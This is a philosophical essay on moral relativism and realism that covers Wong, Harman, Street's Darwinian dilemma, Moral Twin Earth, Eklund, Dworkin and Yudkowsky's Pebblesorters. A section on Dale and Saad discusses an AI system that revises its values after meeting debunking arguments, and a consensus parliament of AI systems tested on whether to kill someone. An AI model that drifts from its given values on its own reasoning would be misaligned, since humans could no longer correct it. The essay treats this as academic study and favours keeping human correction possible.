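David Wong thinks that more than one morality can be true, but that many possible moralities are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from human nature. People have many needs and are often self-interested, and morality serves to help them cooperate and to help each of them flourish. An adequate morality must therefore include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. It must also leave room for personal ties, and so cannot require people to be impartial all the time, because they need a secure identity and the ability to act effectively, and they develop both in settings such as the family.

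These requirements exclude some codes, but more than one code can meet them. Wong contrasts moralities that emphasise family and community with moralities that emphasise individual freedom. Both kinds can include rights and concern for the general welfare, but they give them different priorities. Someone who lives by one of them can say that a code without reciprocity is inadequate, and can defend this without relying only on the values of her own society, but she can say only that the other adequate morality is not hers. Wong thinks many people already sense this when they disagree with someone they find reasonable and become less confident that their own view is the only right one. He calls this experience moral ambivalence.

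David Copp's theory is similar but leaves less room for variety. He argues that a code is justified in a society if the society would be rational to choose it, given its needs and values. Every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation, and Copp thinks that these needs matter more than a society's particular values, so all justified codes will be much alike.

A sceptic could ask why the functions of morality should have any authority. A warrior who cares more about glory than flourishing may accept everything Wong says about human nature and still not care that his code does badly by Wong's test. Wong could answer that a code which ignores cooperation and flourishing is not a morality, but the warrior may not mind what we call his code. Wong's test is useful for identifying which codes do what human beings need a morality to do, but it gives the warrior no new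 reason to change.

Wong bases the requirements on human nature, so they do not automatically apply to other agents, though some might. If Harman's visitors travel in groups, they presumably have to cooperate, and if they are at all self-interested, they will need something like reciprocity. But visitors who hatched as adults and never had families would not need families to develop an identity, so Wong's reason for limiting impartiality would not apply to them.

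Even a morality that served all of Wong's functions for the visitors might not benefit us. They need to cooperate with each other, but they need to cooperate with us only if we can help or harm them, and Harman's Martians are invulnerable. We could agree that their code enables them to cooperate and flourish, and still find that it permits them to kill us. The principle that an adequate morality must promote the flourishing of everyone it affects, whatever their species, is attractive, but it is itself a moral principle and goes beyond the claim that groups need rules to cooperate.

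### Slavery and moral progress

Most people believe that the abolition of slavery in the United States was moral progress. Suppose that slavery was permissible by the standards Americans accepted before the Civil War and impermissible by the standards they accepted afterwards. A relativist can say that the standards changed. But to say that they *improved*, she seems to need a standard that applies to both periods, which relativists deny we have.

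One reply is that the earlier standards already counted against slavery. Harman imagines two societies in which slavery is hereditary and everyone accepts it, including the slaves. In the first, other parts of the moral agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. People miss this because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. If someone exposes the myth, people will see that their agreement is incoherent, and they may change it. Even by the old agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves, so a dissident who says this is right although everyone around her disagrees.

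According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist can point out that people in the United States argued against slavery before the Civil War, and that progress came when others accepted the implications of values they already held. But a relativist also has to say whose values these were. Slaveholders, abolitionists and enslaved people lived in the same country, and many of them also belonged to churches with their own standards. If "the code of the society" means the code that powerful people accepted, the relativist gives slaveholders an authority that the people they enslaved had good reason to dispute.

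In Harman's second society, nothing in the moral agreement counts against slavery. We can say that this society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist there, but Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to call it morally wrong *of the owners* to keep slaves. He doubts that there could be many such societies, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. Still, habit and self-interest might outweigh that pressure. The threat of a revolt could then give the owners a reason to change. Harman thinks one difference between slaves and animals is that slaves can organise.

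This may well be how some societies gave up slavery, but it is hard to accept as an account of progress. If the slaves in the second society had been too weak to rebel, their owners might have had no reason to free them, and by Harman's argument it would not have been wrong of the owners to keep them. One might object that the slaves accepted the agreement only because they had no choice. Harman replies that the principle that forced agreements are not binding is itself part of *our* moral agreement. The second society might not have that principle, and the slaves, who needed it most, would be unable to add it.

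Other relativists can call abolition progress without looking for reasons the slaveholders already had. On Prinz's view, people who approve of abolition can truly say it was right, and on MacFarlane's they can add that anyone who called it a decline spoke falsely. A slaveholder could say the opposite just as truly by his own standards. Velleman also argues that progress is possible in a world of local moralities, even if those moralities never disagree.

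Wong can offer a standard that belongs to neither slaveholders nor abolitionists. A slave society gets people to work together by force and prevents the people it enslaves from flourishing. If an adequate morality has to help *everyone* in a society to flourish, slavery fails the test and abolition was progress. But if it only has to help most people, or those whom the society recognises as full members, a stable slave society might pass. The answer depends on whose flourishing counts, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

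## Realism and a standard common to all agents

A moral realist can call the abolition of slavery progress even if nothing in the slaveholders' own code counted against slavery. If slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, then people who approved of it were mistaken, and a code that forbids it is closer to the truth. Realism therefore supplies the neutral standard that relativists say we lack. But the standard is of little use unless we can tell which codes come close to it. It also applies to two communities only if both are talking about the same thing when they call acts wrong. Philosophers have attacked realism on both points.

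### Mistakes that reflection would not correct

Some constructivists, like realists, think we can be wrong about values. On one constructivist view, Ann has a reason to exercise if she would judge that she does after bringing all her judgements into harmony with each other and with the facts. She may be wrong about this now, because she hasn't finished reflecting. Realists add that Ann could finish reflecting and still be wrong, as Street explains in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

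Street illustrates the difference with Peter Railton's theory of what is good for a person. On this theory, roughly, a long life is good for Ann if she would want to want one, given full information. If her attitudes changed so much that she would no longer want to want one, even with full information, a long life would no longer be good for her. A realist can say that it would still be good for her, and that Ann might be missing something even if she were coherent, knew every relevant fact and was perfectly content with her values.

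Many people find this hard to believe about Ann's own good, since it seems odd that something could be good for her if she wouldn't care about it however well she understood it. It is easier to believe about how she treats others. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would be making no mistake, but for a realist his approval of torture is an error. A realist can also say that Harman's visitors from outer space would be wrong to attack us, even if they have no motive to spare us. Unfortunately, if Caligula's reasoning would not reveal his error to him, ours might not reveal our errors either.

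### How accurate a moral code is

Realists hold that a single judgement, such as "torture is wrong", is either true or false, except in borderline cases. A moral code contains many standards, and most codes are probably right about some things and wrong about others. One code can therefore be more accurate than another, even though no true judgement is truer than any other.

Suppose two codes answer the same ten questions. The first gets nine right but permits slavery. The second forbids slavery but gives four wrong answers about small debts and white lies. If we count errors, the first code is more accurate, with one error against four. If we weight the error about slavery at 1,000 and the others at 1 each, the second is far more accurate. Weighting errors by importance seems the better method, but the weights are moral claims too. A realist who wants to rank codes therefore needs truths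 about how serious wrongs are, as well as about which acts are wrong. If some wrongs are incomparable, some pairs of codes may be incomparable too.

A moral code can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. If it forbids slavery only because slavery is inefficient, it will permit slavery if slavery becomes efficient. We should therefore judge a code by its answers to questions that have not yet come up as well as to those that have.

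Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish two ways our moral beliefs might be inaccurate. They might be wrong about matters of immense importance, or they might be slightly off because we think in parochial categories that only approximate the moral truth. Acting on the first kind of error may cause a catastrophe, while someone whose beliefs are only slightly off may do tolerably well. So we can admit that our moral code is almost certainly not *exactly* right without having much reason to give it up.

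### Truths that depend on the kind of agent

A standard that applies to all agents need not require the same things of all of them. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and an alien who denied this would be mistaken. Similarly, a realist can hold that companionship is good for humans and bad for members of some solitary species, and that both claims are true whoever makes them.

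Peter Geach argued that "good", like "big" or "tall", applies to a thing only as a member of some kind. Deep roots are good in an oak, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are good in a violin. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) uses such an account to defend naturalist moral realism, the view that natural facts settle the moral facts.

When a moral truth depends on the kind of agent, there is one correct answer about humans and perhaps another about the visitors, but anyone who gives a different answer about humans is wrong. By contrast, on MacFarlane's relativism about truth, the claim that it was wrong of Daniel to eat a particular chicken can be true by Maya's standards and false by Daniel's. Both are judging the same act by the same man, so the difference in truth can't come from a difference in the kind of agent.

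Kind-dependence does not imply that everything a species might approve of is acceptable. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If lions could make moral judgements and approved of this, the killing would still be bad for the cubs. Similarly, safety and company may be worthless to Harman's visitors, but they are good for us, and the visitors would deprive us of them by attacking. Whether this gives the visitors a duty to leave us alone is a further moral question, and a realist thinks it has an answer that does not depend on what they or we think.

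### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument is about how we could know such answers. She starts by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Animals that treated danger as a reason to approach would soon have died, while those that cared for their young left more descendants. She thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies, which we partly share with chimpanzees, rather than complete moral judgements, and that these tendencies strongly influenced the judgements we now make. If we had evolved more like bees, we might care intensely about the community and think our own survival good only to the extent that it helped others.

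Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truths that do not depend on our attitudes. Street argues that they have only two options, and that both are bad.

The first option is to say that natural selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by extraordinary luck. Since so many other sets of values are possible, we should conclude that most of our own are probably mistaken.

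Street argues that careful reflection can't correct for evolution's influence on our values, because we can test a value only against other values, and evolution has influenced those as well. If nearly all the values we start with are wrong, making them coherent won't bring us closer to the truth.

The second option is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, just as it selected cheetahs for speed and giraffes for long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and judges it as a scientific hypothesis. Her alternative is that moral judgements helped our ancestors reproduce because they led to useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. Parents who thought they should feed their children fed them, so they had more surviving descendants.

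Street thinks her explanation is better than the tracking account in three ways. It is simpler, because it does not mention moral truths. It is clearer, because the tracking account does not show how recognising moral truths would help an animal survive, as noticing a fire or a predator does. And it explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and many of us now think this tendency is a mistake. Street can explain the tendency, because our ancestors gained from helping relatives and people likely to return the favour. The tracking account cannot, because if the tendency is a mistake, we did not acquire it by recognising a truth that we ought to favour our own group.

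Perhaps our ability to recognise moral truths is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. Street replies that this talent grew out of simpler abilities to learn about the physical world, which helped our ancestors to survive. A realist would have to name a similarly simple moral ability, and would face the same dilemma when explaining how we acquired it.

Some realists defend the second option directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. David Enoch developed a different reply, that our values and the moral truths have a common explanation. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if someone set both by the same signal. Suppose survival is usually good. Natural selection made us value what helps us survive, and such things tend to be good because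 survival is good. Our values would then be roughly accurate without extraordinary luck, even though our ancestors never perceived a moral truth.

This reply assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of belief Street asked realists to defend. But it's not clear that we could defend any large group of beliefs without relying on some of them. We use our eyes, for example, when we study how reliable human eyesight is. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a normative claim is true and what follows if it is false. He argues that realists have an acceptable answer either way, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had about moral knowledge.

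The common explanation is less helpful when we compare ourselves with very different agents. Thoughtful bees could argue that the survival of the hive matters in itself, that natural selection made them care about it, and that their values are therefore roughly accurate. Our argument has the same form, with individual survival in place of the hive's. If individual survival matters in itself, our argument is sound and theirs is not, but each side must use its own values to conclude that its argument is the sound one. The explanation shows how our values could be accurate despite their origins, but not that they are more accurate than the bees'.

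Pain may be the realists' best example, since it seems bad for whoever feels it, whatever anyone believes. Street asks what makes a sensation pain. If people could thoroughly enjoy pain, it would not obviously be bad for them. If only a sensation that we dislike can be pain, its badness seems to depend on our attitudes. A realist could answer that disliking a sensation is different from judging it bad. On this view, a sensation is bad for anyone who dislikes it, even someone who believes on philosophical grounds that pain is not bad. Street counts such dislikes among our evaluative attitudes, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as realism. On both views, whether the pain is bad depends on the sufferer and not on who is judging.

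### Debunking the values of artificial agents

Philosophers call arguments like Street's evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad explain them with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection shaped our values the way the pill shaped your belief.

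Dale and Saad ask what this means for the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. If a debunking argument against all our values succeeded, we would have no justified values to give such a system. Telling it to follow the true morality, whatever that is, would not help, because the judgement that it ought to do so is one of the values the argument would have undermined.

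They regard such sweeping arguments as the least plausible, and stress that all debunking arguments are very controversial. Arguments against particular values could still make a practical difference. For example, humans might be biased against digital minds because our ancestors gained by cooperating with some beings and not with others. If so, we would have less reason to ignore what digital minds want when we decide which values to give to AI systems.

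Constructivists also have to address the problem. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept if fully informed, and people would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong if they knew how that belief had evolved. Evidence about its evolution would then be evidence against the belief.

A capable AI system might also discover debunking arguments by itself. If its developers never exposed it to them during training, it might change its values when it encountered them later. It could also reason that humans chose its values, that humans are imperfectly rational products of evolution, and that they often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad think it is safer for such a system to change its values too little than too much, because humans can correct the first kind of error later.

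Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. One possible test would use three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The three would receive invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to moral truth, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad admit that requiring agreement is less attractive where doing nothing is dangerous, as when driving on a highway. Even where the requirement works as a safeguard, agreement would be only weak evidence that the parliament had found the moral truth, since humans would have chosen the members' outlooks.

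### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose that realists can answer Street. They still have to show that agents with very different values are talking about the same thing.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". If one of them says that water is XYZ and one of us says that it is H₂O, we are not disagreeing, because the word refers to a different liquid on each planet.

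The realists David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton hold similar theories of moral words, on which "good" refers to whichever natural property regulates our use of the word, as H₂O regulates our use of "water". Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that accepting such a theory leads to relativism.

Their argument uses a planet called Moral Twin Earth. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which people on Earth apply "good" to whatever maximises happiness, while Twin Earthlings apply it to what they could will as a universal law. Both groups use the word to decide what to do, and both resent people who ignore it. Suppose the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. An Earthling says that pushing him would be good, and a Twin Earthling says that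 it would not. According to the theory, "good" refers to a different property on each planet, so both speakers can be right.

But they seem to disagree in a way that the two speakers who talked about water did not. If the theory is correct, they are talking past each other, as Maya and Daniel are if contextualism is true. The theory therefore gives each planet its own standard, although the realist was looking for one that applied to everyone.

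Some realists accept that the two speakers do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who recommend this reply despite our intuitions. Others try to show that the speakers do disagree. In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson argues that people can have a genuine moral disagreement even if their words refer to different things. This is plausible if moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes, as Stevenson thought. But neither reply restores the common standard, because both allow that each speaker may be saying something true, and so neither speaker has shown that the other's code is less accurate.

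According to Street, a thoroughgoing realist has to say that if we use "good" for one property and another community uses it for a different one, both communities are still trying to describe goodness. The realist also has to say that there is a fact about which of the two properties, if either, is goodness, and that this fact doesn't depend on how either community feels.

One way to support this claim is to say that some properties are "reference magnets", meaning that a word can refer to them even if people often misapply it. People once mistook pyrite for gold, but their word "gold" did not refer to a mixture of gold and pyrite. Gold is easier to refer to because it is a natural kind and the mixture is not. If wrongness is a reference magnet, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings are both talking about it, and at least one of their codes contains serious mistakes.

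Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" differently, using an account of what it is to interpret someone correctly and assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. If those moral assumptions are true, this could explain why the two communities mean the same thing. But it gives us no independent way to check the assumptions, and an interpreter from Moral Twin Earth would presumably start from different ones.

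### Our "ought" and theirs

Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a harder problem. Suppose that nothing makes the two communities' words refer to the same property, and that we know everything about what people ought to do. The other community knows just as much about what people ought\* to do, where "ought\*" guides their decisions as "ought" guides ours but often applies to different acts. Neither community has any false beliefs. Is there any sense in which we are right to follow our concept and they are wrong to follow theirs?

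McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* presents the problem through a character called Bad Guy. We tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something horrible. He replies, correctly, that he did what he ought\* to have done. If we say that he had good reasons not to do it, he can say that he had good reasons\* to do it. He can match every criticism we make with one of his own, and his will be true as well. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

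In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) says that the symmetry is no problem for what he calls mere realism. Mere realists believe there are objective facts about what people ought to do, and they can accept equally objective facts about what people ought\* to do. The symmetry is a problem for *ardent* realists, who think that reality itself somehow favours some acts over others. Eklund suspects that many realists want this, even if they don't say so.

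An ardent realist might say that our concepts are privileged. Eklund asks whether "privileged" is a normative word. If it means something like "the concepts we ought to use", the other community can reply that their concepts are privileged\*. If it is purely descriptive, it is hard to see why it should settle what to do. For example, it might mean that our concepts pick out properties more fundamental to the structure of the world, as mass is more fundamental than being a chair. But we could admit that their property was more fundamental than ours and still wonder why that should make us push people off bridges.

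Eklund therefore thinks the ardent realist does better to deny that such a community is possible. Perhaps any word that plays the same part in deliberation as "ought" must refer to the same property, whatever people apply it to. "Ought\*" would then be another word for "ought", and the other community would have false beliefs. Reference magnets could have much the same effect. But it is mysterious how a word's part in deliberation could fix what it refers to. Other communities might also have a complete system for deciding how to live whose concepts don't correspond one-to-one with ours. We would then have the same difficulty stating the question of which system to use.

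McPherson is more optimistic. In his review, he complains that Eklund rejects the appeal to genuinely normative properties in a single paragraph, though the argument depends heavily on it. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018), McPherson argues that ardent realists do not need to claim that a word's role in deliberation fixes its reference, and that this claim would not give them what they want.

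Eklund suspects that there may be no further question about which concepts reality favours. Even if so, Bad Guy still ought not to have done what he did, and we can condemn and stop him without making a mistake. But we can't say that he is wrong about the world unless he is also mistaken about what he ought\* to do. Realism would then allow us to call another agent's values inaccurate only if the agent shares our moral concepts.

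### Whether informed agents would agree

Parfit hoped that disagreement would not go so deep. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that we and others would have similar normative beliefs if everyone knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and was free from distorting influences. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to maintain that we can recognise normative truths.

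The definition of realism doesn't require convergence, because there might be moral truths that some agents could never discover, just as there are mathematical truths that nobody will ever prove. Convergence wouldn't prove realism either, since Korsgaard, a constructivist, also thinks that all rational agents are committed to valuing rational choice. But a realist would have a good explanation if independent inquirers kept reaching the same moral conclusions. If they didn't, she would have to explain why only some of them had found the truth.

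The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) argues that coherent reflection would not be enough to make all possible agents agree, because those who start with different values may end up with different coherent views. We could also require sound moral judgement, but then we would need to know which view was correct before deciding who qualified. Parfit's condition about distorting influences carries a similar risk. If we treat every persistent disagreement as a sign of distortion, nothing could count against his claim. His condition about shared concepts also excludes Eklund's other community, so even complete convergence would not answer Eklund.

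Evidence about humans is of limited use in assessing Parfit's claim. Nearly all human societies think that parents should look after their children. A realist would expect this agreement if the belief is true and people can recognise that it is, but Street would expect it anyway, since all humans share an evolutionary history. Agreement between humans and AI systems may be even weaker evidence because, as Dale and Saad point out, humans help choose those systems' values.

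Agreement with agents with a very different origin would be stronger evidence for realism. Suppose that intelligent bees, who began by caring only about the hive, came to think after long reflection that it is wrong to sacrifice one bee for a small benefit to the rest. Their evolutionary history would not explain this, and a realist could say that they had discovered a moral truth. We would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the bees needed to trade with us and adopted some of our rules because they benefited from doing so. It would be more revealing to know what Harman's invulnerable Martians thought, since they could gain nothing by sparing us.

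Disagreement would count most against Parfit if the other agents reasoned as well as we do. If they accepted our mathematics and physics, understood our moral arguments, used the same moral concepts and still saw nothing wrong with torture, we could not easily blame ignorance or stupidity. A realist could insist that they were blind to moral truth, but they could say the same about us. We would need evidence, apart from the disagreement itself, that they were the ones who were blind.

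## Judging other agents by one's own values

If very different agents reasoned as well as we do and still saw nothing wrong with torture, many people would say that their values and ours only differ. The reasoning behind this usually goes something like this:

1. No neutral standard ranks moral codes.
2. One code is better than another only if a neutral standard ranks it higher.
3. So no code is better than another.

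Realists reject the first premise. Even if it is true, the conclusion still depends on the second premise, which people rarely state and which is harder to defend than it looks.

### Equal validity

This argument doesn't show that all moral codes are equally good, or equally valid, though people who accept it often go on to say so. Calling two codes equally good is still a way of ranking them. If one code can be better than another only by a neutral standard, then presumably two codes can be equally good only by a neutral standard, and according to the first premise there isn't one.

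The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, gives an example from art. He thinks Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, and would defend this by pointing to Picasso's originality and range. But he denies that either Picasso or Beethoven was greater than the other, and also that they were exactly equal. He argues that we can measure an artist's achievement only as a response to a tradition, so we can make rough comparisons across traditions but not fine ones. He admits that he could not prove this claim about art to everyone's satisfaction.

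Dworkin also denies that we should believe there is no right answer when we can't find one. Someone who has thought hard about abortion and finds neither side's arguments stronger can say that she is uncertain, but to say that there is no right answer, she needs a reason to think that neither side *could* have a good enough argument. The Catholic Church has argued that people who are uncertain whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if the fetus were a person. That argument may worry someone who is uncertain, but it can't move someone convinced that the question has no right answer. Similarly, if Maya can't show that her code is better than Daniel's, she has a reason to be less confident that it is, but not a reason to believe that neither is better.

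People sometimes call moral codes "equally valid" when they mean only that the codes are equally entitled to respect. Maya can respect Daniel's right to live by his code and still think it worse than hers. If all codes were equally good, a code that told its followers to persecute everyone else would be as good as one that told them to be tolerant.

### Whether a ranking has to be neutral

A moral standard need not favour the people who hold it. A society that values kindness to strangers may notice that its neighbours are kinder to strangers, and conclude that the neighbours' code is better on this point. The second premise probably still seems plausible because we want judges to be neutral. We would not let a mother judge a baking competition her son had entered, since she might give him the prize however his cakes tasted.

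We lack a neutral standard that matters for comparing moral codes, because we can't decide which standards matter without relying on some values. Other neutral standards are easy to find. For example, we could rank codes by how few rules they contain. That standard might belong to none of the codes, but nobody would care about the result. If cruelty ranked above kindness by a neutral standard, most of us would reject the standard.

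Dworkin rejects the second premise because he thinks we cannot step outside morality to judge it. He calls people who try "archimedeans", after Archimedes, who is supposed to have said that he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. Dworkin imagines people arguing about abortion when the fetus has a serious abnormality. One says that it is forbidden, another that it is required, and a third that it is permissible but not required. A fourth says that they are all mistaken, because moral judgements cannot be true or false. Even if he thinks he has stayed out of the argument, the fourth person is in practice on the same side as the third, because both think it a mistake to demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds.

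An archimedean might answer that he objects only to the claim that abortion is *objectively* wrong. Dworkin replies that people who say this usually mean that abortion would be wrong even if nobody thought so. That is another moral claim, and anyone who denies it implies that abortion is acceptable wherever people approve of it. To give the archimedean a non-moral claim to deny, Dworkin has to invent moral particles, or "morons", that act on our nervous systems and make us aware of what is wrong, and he points out that nobody believes in them.

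On Dworkin's view, the claim that a code permitting slavery is no worse than one forbidding it is a moral claim about slavery. It needs a moral reason to support it, such as a reason to think that what happens to slaves does not count against a code. The lack of a neutral standard is not a moral reason.

An obvious objection is that we can reject a whole subject without taking part in it. An astronomer who says that all horoscopes are worthless has not cast a horoscope. Dworkin answers that astrologers make causal claims, which scientists can test, whereas moral judgements are not causal claims. But moral judgements could fail in other ways. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, argued that if something were truly good, anyone who knew about it would pursue it, and that nothing is like that. Dworkin thinks people do not ordinarily mean this by "good", since they know that others can contemplate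 equality, for example, without feeling drawn to it.

Dworkin may not have refuted every error theorist, but people who say that values only differ are seldom error theorists. They usually still want to say that torture is wrong, while denying that a code which allows it is any worse than their own. Dworkin's argument is strongest against this combination of views, since it is hard to see how a code could permit a terrible wrong without being worse for it.

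### Quasi-realism

Simon Blackburn also thinks that we can compare codes only from within our own values, though he starts from expressivism. In his theory, quasi-realism, he accepts that moral judgements express attitudes and tries to show that we can still speak of moral truth, knowledge and error. If Maya says that the slaveholders' code was worse than hers, she is opposing it, much as she opposes slavery when she calls it wrong. She doesn't need a neutral standard for this, any more than she needs one to condemn slavery.

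Blackburn, an expressivist, thinks cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims. Expressivism may seem to commit him to saying that cruelty is wrong only because we disapprove of it, but he takes this as a moral claim about what makes cruelty wrong, and finds it offensive. He can add that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone enjoyed watching it. In saying so, he expresses his disapproval of cruelty in that imagined world as well as in this one.

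Dworkin objected that this leaves Blackburn with nothing distinctive to say, and compared Blackburn's theory to the Cheshire Cat, which vanishes and leaves only its grin. Blackburn agrees that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on our attitudes. If he adds that attitudes are all there really is, he seems to contradict himself, and if he doesn't, he no longer disagrees with the realists.

Blackburn (1996) replied that he agreed with most of Dworkin's paper, and had thought he was the first to make its central point. His main aim was to explain moral judgement, rather than to deny something that realists believe. A belief should fit the world, whereas a motive leads us to change it. If the essential function of moral judgements is to motivate us, we need to explain how they can also be true or false, and why we have the right to argue about them as we do about facts. He also pointed out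 that if "genocide is objectively wrong" means only that genocide would be wrong whatever people thought, expressivists can say it too. Dworkin therefore had no basis for complaining that they want to revise what people ordinarily think.

Blackburn seems right that there is something here to explain, whether or not his explanation works. But he and Dworkin agree that we need values to compare moral codes. In Blackburn's phrase, "it takes a value to make a value", and we also need a value to undermine one.

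If we can rank moral codes by our values, slaveholders can rank them by theirs, and will probably reach the opposite result. One might object that this makes ranking too easy, but it doesn't follow that both sides are right just because both can claim to have the better code. Anyone who says they are both right has to agree with the slaveholders as well as with us.

We should still care why others disagree. Dworkin thinks we can be more confident that slavery is wrong if we can explain why people once defended it, for example because they profited from it or had false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Without such an explanation, he thinks we should be more modest. But we don't lose our reasons for condemning slavery when we can't explain why someone disagrees, because those reasons were never mainly about the psychology of slaveholders.

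Dworkin also denies that widespread disagreement shows there is nothing to be right about. If millions of people claimed to have seen unicorns but gave wildly different descriptions, we would doubt them all, because real unicorns would have caused more similar reports. Moral facts don't cause beliefs, so we shouldn't expect moral beliefs to be as uniform. Street could then ask why our beliefs should match facts that had no part in causing them. Dworkin answers that he would sooner accept an unexplained capacity for moral judgement than accept that there is nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun. Most of us would make the same choice, but Street thinks we don't have to, because we can go on condemning torture if we give up the idea that moral truth is independent of our attitudes.

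### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, describes a species called the Pebblesorters that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think the only good reason to eat is to be able to sort more pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but they all agree that a heap of 23 is correct and a heap of 8 is not. The reader eventually notices that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles.

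The Pebblesorters sometimes make mistakes. A leader called Biko once built a heap of 91, and his followers copied it for centuries before anyone realised it was incorrect (91 = 7 × 13). Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103, showing that 1,957 = 19 × 103.

Whether 91 is prime does not depend on fashion, and the Pebblesorters learned something when they scattered Biko's heaps. The Heap Relativists among them are therefore wrong to conclude from this history that no heap is really incorrect and that opinions about heaps merely change with fashion. A question can have an answer even if people disagree about it for centuries and cannot say what they are looking for.

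Most Pebblesorters make a different mistake. They are about to build an artificial intelligence and assume any sufficiently intelligent mind will make correct heaps, because intelligent creatures have always made better heaps than stupid ones. But a machine could know that 8 is not prime and still build heaps of 8. Similarly, a Pebblesorter might understand everything we say about suffering and see no reason to stop sorting pebbles.

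Yudkowsky does not think that we and the Pebblesorters have different opinions about what is right. In *The Meaning of Right*, an essay from the same year, he compares two ways of understanding the word "sexy". It could refer to the tastes of whoever is judging, or to one particular taste regardless of who is judging. He understands "right" in the second way. When he asks whether an act was right, he is asking whether people survived, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that he could not write down. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but the pill would not make killing right, because his wanting to kill does not change the answer to any of those questions.

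When the Pebblesorters call something "correct", they are talking only about heaps. We can agree that a heap of 13 is correct in their sense, and they can agree that saving a child is right in ours. Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. He thinks humans are better than Pebblesorters because we care about sentient lives and they don't. They can say just as truly that they surpass us by their own standard, but he regards that as only a fact about heaps.

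So the Pebblesorters can say the same of us, and Yudkowsky accepts this. It doesn't follow that either side's claims are matters of opinion. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Timothy Williamson asked why two communities that do not really disagree could not both be stating truths that are independent of our minds. Which property a word picks out depends on us, as it does for every word. For example, we chose what to call prime numbers, but 91 is divisible by 7 whatever words we use.

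Someone who thinks that values only differ could grant all this and still ask why we should do what is right rather than build heaps. Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't look for an answer outside our own values. Even if a light in the sky told us that pain was better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to obey it. He is surely right that the light's saying so would not settle the matter. But a Pebblesorter could say the same about a light that told him to build heaps of 8. An ardent realist wants to say that the world itself favours our values over the Pebblesorter's, and Yudkowsky's theory doesn't allow that.

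His account is more convincing about Pebblesorters than about other people. It is easy to believe that we do not disagree with a creature that talks only about heaps, but Maya and Daniel are both talking about whether to eat the same chicken. If their standards differ enough, then on his account they may be asking different questions too. Yudkowsky hopes that human beings are similar enough to reach much the same answers if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He makes an exception for people such as a psychopath who finds a pie with two others and insists on having all of it. He says that fairness means each of them gets a third, even if one of them will not accept that. If Maya and Daniel differed as much as the psychopath and the other two, his account would have the same difficulty as contextualism.

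Yudkowsky also needs to explain how we can be wrong about what is right. He says that the word "right" covers both our present values and the arguments that would persuade us if we heard them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem for views that define moral truth by where our reflection would end. Reflection might go wrong and lead us to value making as many bricks as possible, and on such a view making bricks would then be what matters. Yudkowsky could reply that an argument that led us to value bricks would be more like the pill than like a good argument. But we have to use the values we already have to tell good arguments from pills.

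### Coherent eccentrics

The Pebblesorters are strange but not necessarily confused. Street's 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. They know all the relevant facts, and their values fit together perfectly, but almost nobody else shares them. Philosophers use such characters as objections to views like hers. One example is John Rawls's man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass.

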